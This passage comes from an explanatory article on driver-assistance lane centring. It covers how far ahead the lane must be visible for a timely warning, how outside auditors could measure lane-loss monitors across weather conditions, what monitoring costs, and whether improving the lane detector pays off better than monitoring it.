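Any delay in detecting that the lane is gone shortens the warning. If the software takes 3 seconds to confirm the loss, the car needs 8 seconds of lane ahead to give 5 seconds of warning, and the highest speed at which 60 metres of lane is enough falls to 27 km/h. At 110 km/h, the car covers 60 metres in just under 2 seconds, so the lane would run out before the software had confirmed the loss.

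The rule is hard to meet even in good weather, because five seconds at 110 km/h requires 153 metres of visible lane. The camera in Gamerdinger and colleagues' simulation has 1,920 pixels across a 110-degree view, so at that distance a 15-centimetre marking is about two thirds of a pixel wide. A lens with a narrower view would help, and so would a map that extends the lane beyond what the camera can detect. Otherwise the maker has to accept a shorter warning on motorways, which is easier to justify if the driver already has their hands on the wheel.

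L should also be defined as the distance over which the car's lane estimate stays within, say, 20 centimetres of the truth in 95% of similar scenes, not the distance at which the software still finds some kind of line. Otherwise, if the software mistook a tyre track in snow for a lane line and could detect it for 100 metres, the rule would permit 72 km/h with 5 seconds of warning, along the wrong path. The reliability of L therefore depends on the independent evidence and calibration behind it.

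It also covers only the lane. A car that can locate its lane for the next 60 metres can still be going too fast to stop for an obstacle hidden in fog 70 metres ahead.

### Checks by people outside the company

A monitor that a carmaker calibrates on its own recordings can still be inaccurate on the roads its customers use. Outsiders can already partly check for this. Yang and colleagues propose that regulators, rating programmes and auditors could use their method, which compares the car's displayed status with footage from a second camera and the driver's steering. They also recommend reporting both how often outages start and how long they last.

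A fuller audit would report the following measures separately for dry days, daytime rain, wet nights, spray, fog and snow-covered roads:

| Measure | What the auditor records | Why an overall average isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of degraded time with an alert | Good results on dry roads can hide poor ones on wet nights |
| Specificity | Share of other time without an alert, plus false alerts per hour | The same false alert time can come from one long alert or hundreds of short ones |
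| Lead time | Seconds from the alert to the loss of the lane | Five alerts 8 seconds early and five with no notice average 4 seconds |
| Outage length | How long the function or its lane detection stays unavailable | Many short losses and a few long ones can add up to the same total |

To count any of this, the auditor needs to know where the lane really was. A second windscreen camera is cheap, but it can be wrong at the same moments as the car's own camera. Precise positioning and a lane-level map avoid that problem on surveyed roads. The auditor also needs the car's own lane estimate, but most of the models in Yang and colleagues' recordings didn't broadcast even the lane status in a readable form. Requiring makers to provide the estimate in a standard format would probably help auditors more than another laboratory test with a covered lens.

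Recordings have to be longer than those available now. In the one-minute clips that Yang and colleagues analysed, 63% of the Hyundai outages on faded markings were still going when the clip ended, so their full duration is unknown.

The amount of driving required is a serious obstacle. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, an auditor needs around 380 independent episodes of degradation. If a car meets one such episode per hour on wet nights, the test takes about 380 hours of driving for one model and one kind of weather. If a software update then changed the detector, auditors could rerun the new software on stored sensor recordings. This would show whether detection had improved, but not how the car would have steered. Auditors could also collect logs from customers' cars, but they would need to check them against a reference that doesn't depend on the detector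 under test.

### Cost, lost availability and the unknown

Monitors differ greatly in how much computing power they need. The one that Advani and colleagues found most accurate is a small network that works on 167 numbers. LKAlert processed only about two images a second, even on a powerful desktop graphics card. Extra sensors add the cost of the part, wiring, cleaning, and repairs after a minor collision. Maps need continual updates. A maker of inexpensive cars could reasonably start with a wetness sensor and a monitor of the lane output, and leave lidar to cars that already have it.

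If the car switches off lane centring whenever it detects a problem, every false detection also takes the feature away unnecessarily. At LKAlert's false alert rate of 11%, a driver would lose lane centring for about 11 of every 100 hours in which nothing was wrong. Asking the driver to hold the wheel is less disruptive, so a monitor too weak to justify a shutdown can still justify a quiet caution.

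Some conditions will escape every monitor. A monitor trained on past failures detects similar ones, while one that flags unfamiliar scenes misses dangers that look ordinary. A second sensor helps only if the same condition doesn't affect it, and wet snow can cover a camera and a radar within the same minute. Testing can't rule out such cases either. If a car drives 1,000 hours in slush without a silent failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one failure in 330 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level.

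A carmaker can't give a known error rate for conditions it has hardly tested, so the honest course is to count them as unknown. The car could prevent lane centring from starting where the maker has too few recordings, such as on unsurveyed roads in freezing slush, and tell the driver why. This would annoy some owners, but the monitor wouldn't have to detect the failure.

### Is better perception a better investment?

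An engineer with a limited budget might prefer to improve the lane detector, because a lane that the car never loses needs no warning, no quick reaction from the driver and no judgement about false alerts. Suppose the detector fails 100 times and the monitor catches 47 of those failures, leaving 53 silent ones. Halving the number of failures would leave about 26 silent ones. Raising the monitor's sensitivity to about 74% would also leave about 26, but the driver would still have to deal with all 100 failures.

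Better training can improve perception. *HG-Lane* (2026) describes a way to generate bad-weather versions of existing road pictures, so that a lane detector can train on them without anyone labelling the lanes again. The table compares this training with the best of the filters that *HG-Lane* tested, which try to remove the weather from each picture before the detector looks for lanes. The comparison used real pictures, and the score combines missed and false lanes, with 100 as perfect.

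| | Best filter | Training on generated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| Snow | 37.2 | 55.7 |
| Fog | 53.2 | 65.6 |

The training also adds no processing time while driving, whereas the filters took about 5 to 10 milliseconds per picture. This is a strong argument for improving the detector first for rain in which the lines are still visible.

But a score of 56 in snow still leaves many lanes missing or wrong, and the detector doesn't report which ones. As Taylor and colleagues put it, a miss "leaves no trace at run time". A better camera can't see paint under snow, and a network that draws a plausible lane on a white surface may make its mistakes harder to spot. With fewer failures, drivers also have more uneventful trips and less reason to watch. If the remaining failures are the ones that look most like correct detections, the old monitor may catch a smaller share of them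 than before.

Money spent on monitoring can also improve perception. A map or a lidar that finds roadside posts can correct the lane estimate as well as check it. A good monitor also picks out the images on which the detector is likely to have failed, which are the ones worth adding to the detector's training data. A maker could sensibly spend most of its money on perception in ordinary rain, but it would still need a monitor for snow-covered roads, worn lines on wet nights and heavy spray, where even the improved detector will sometimes lose the lane.
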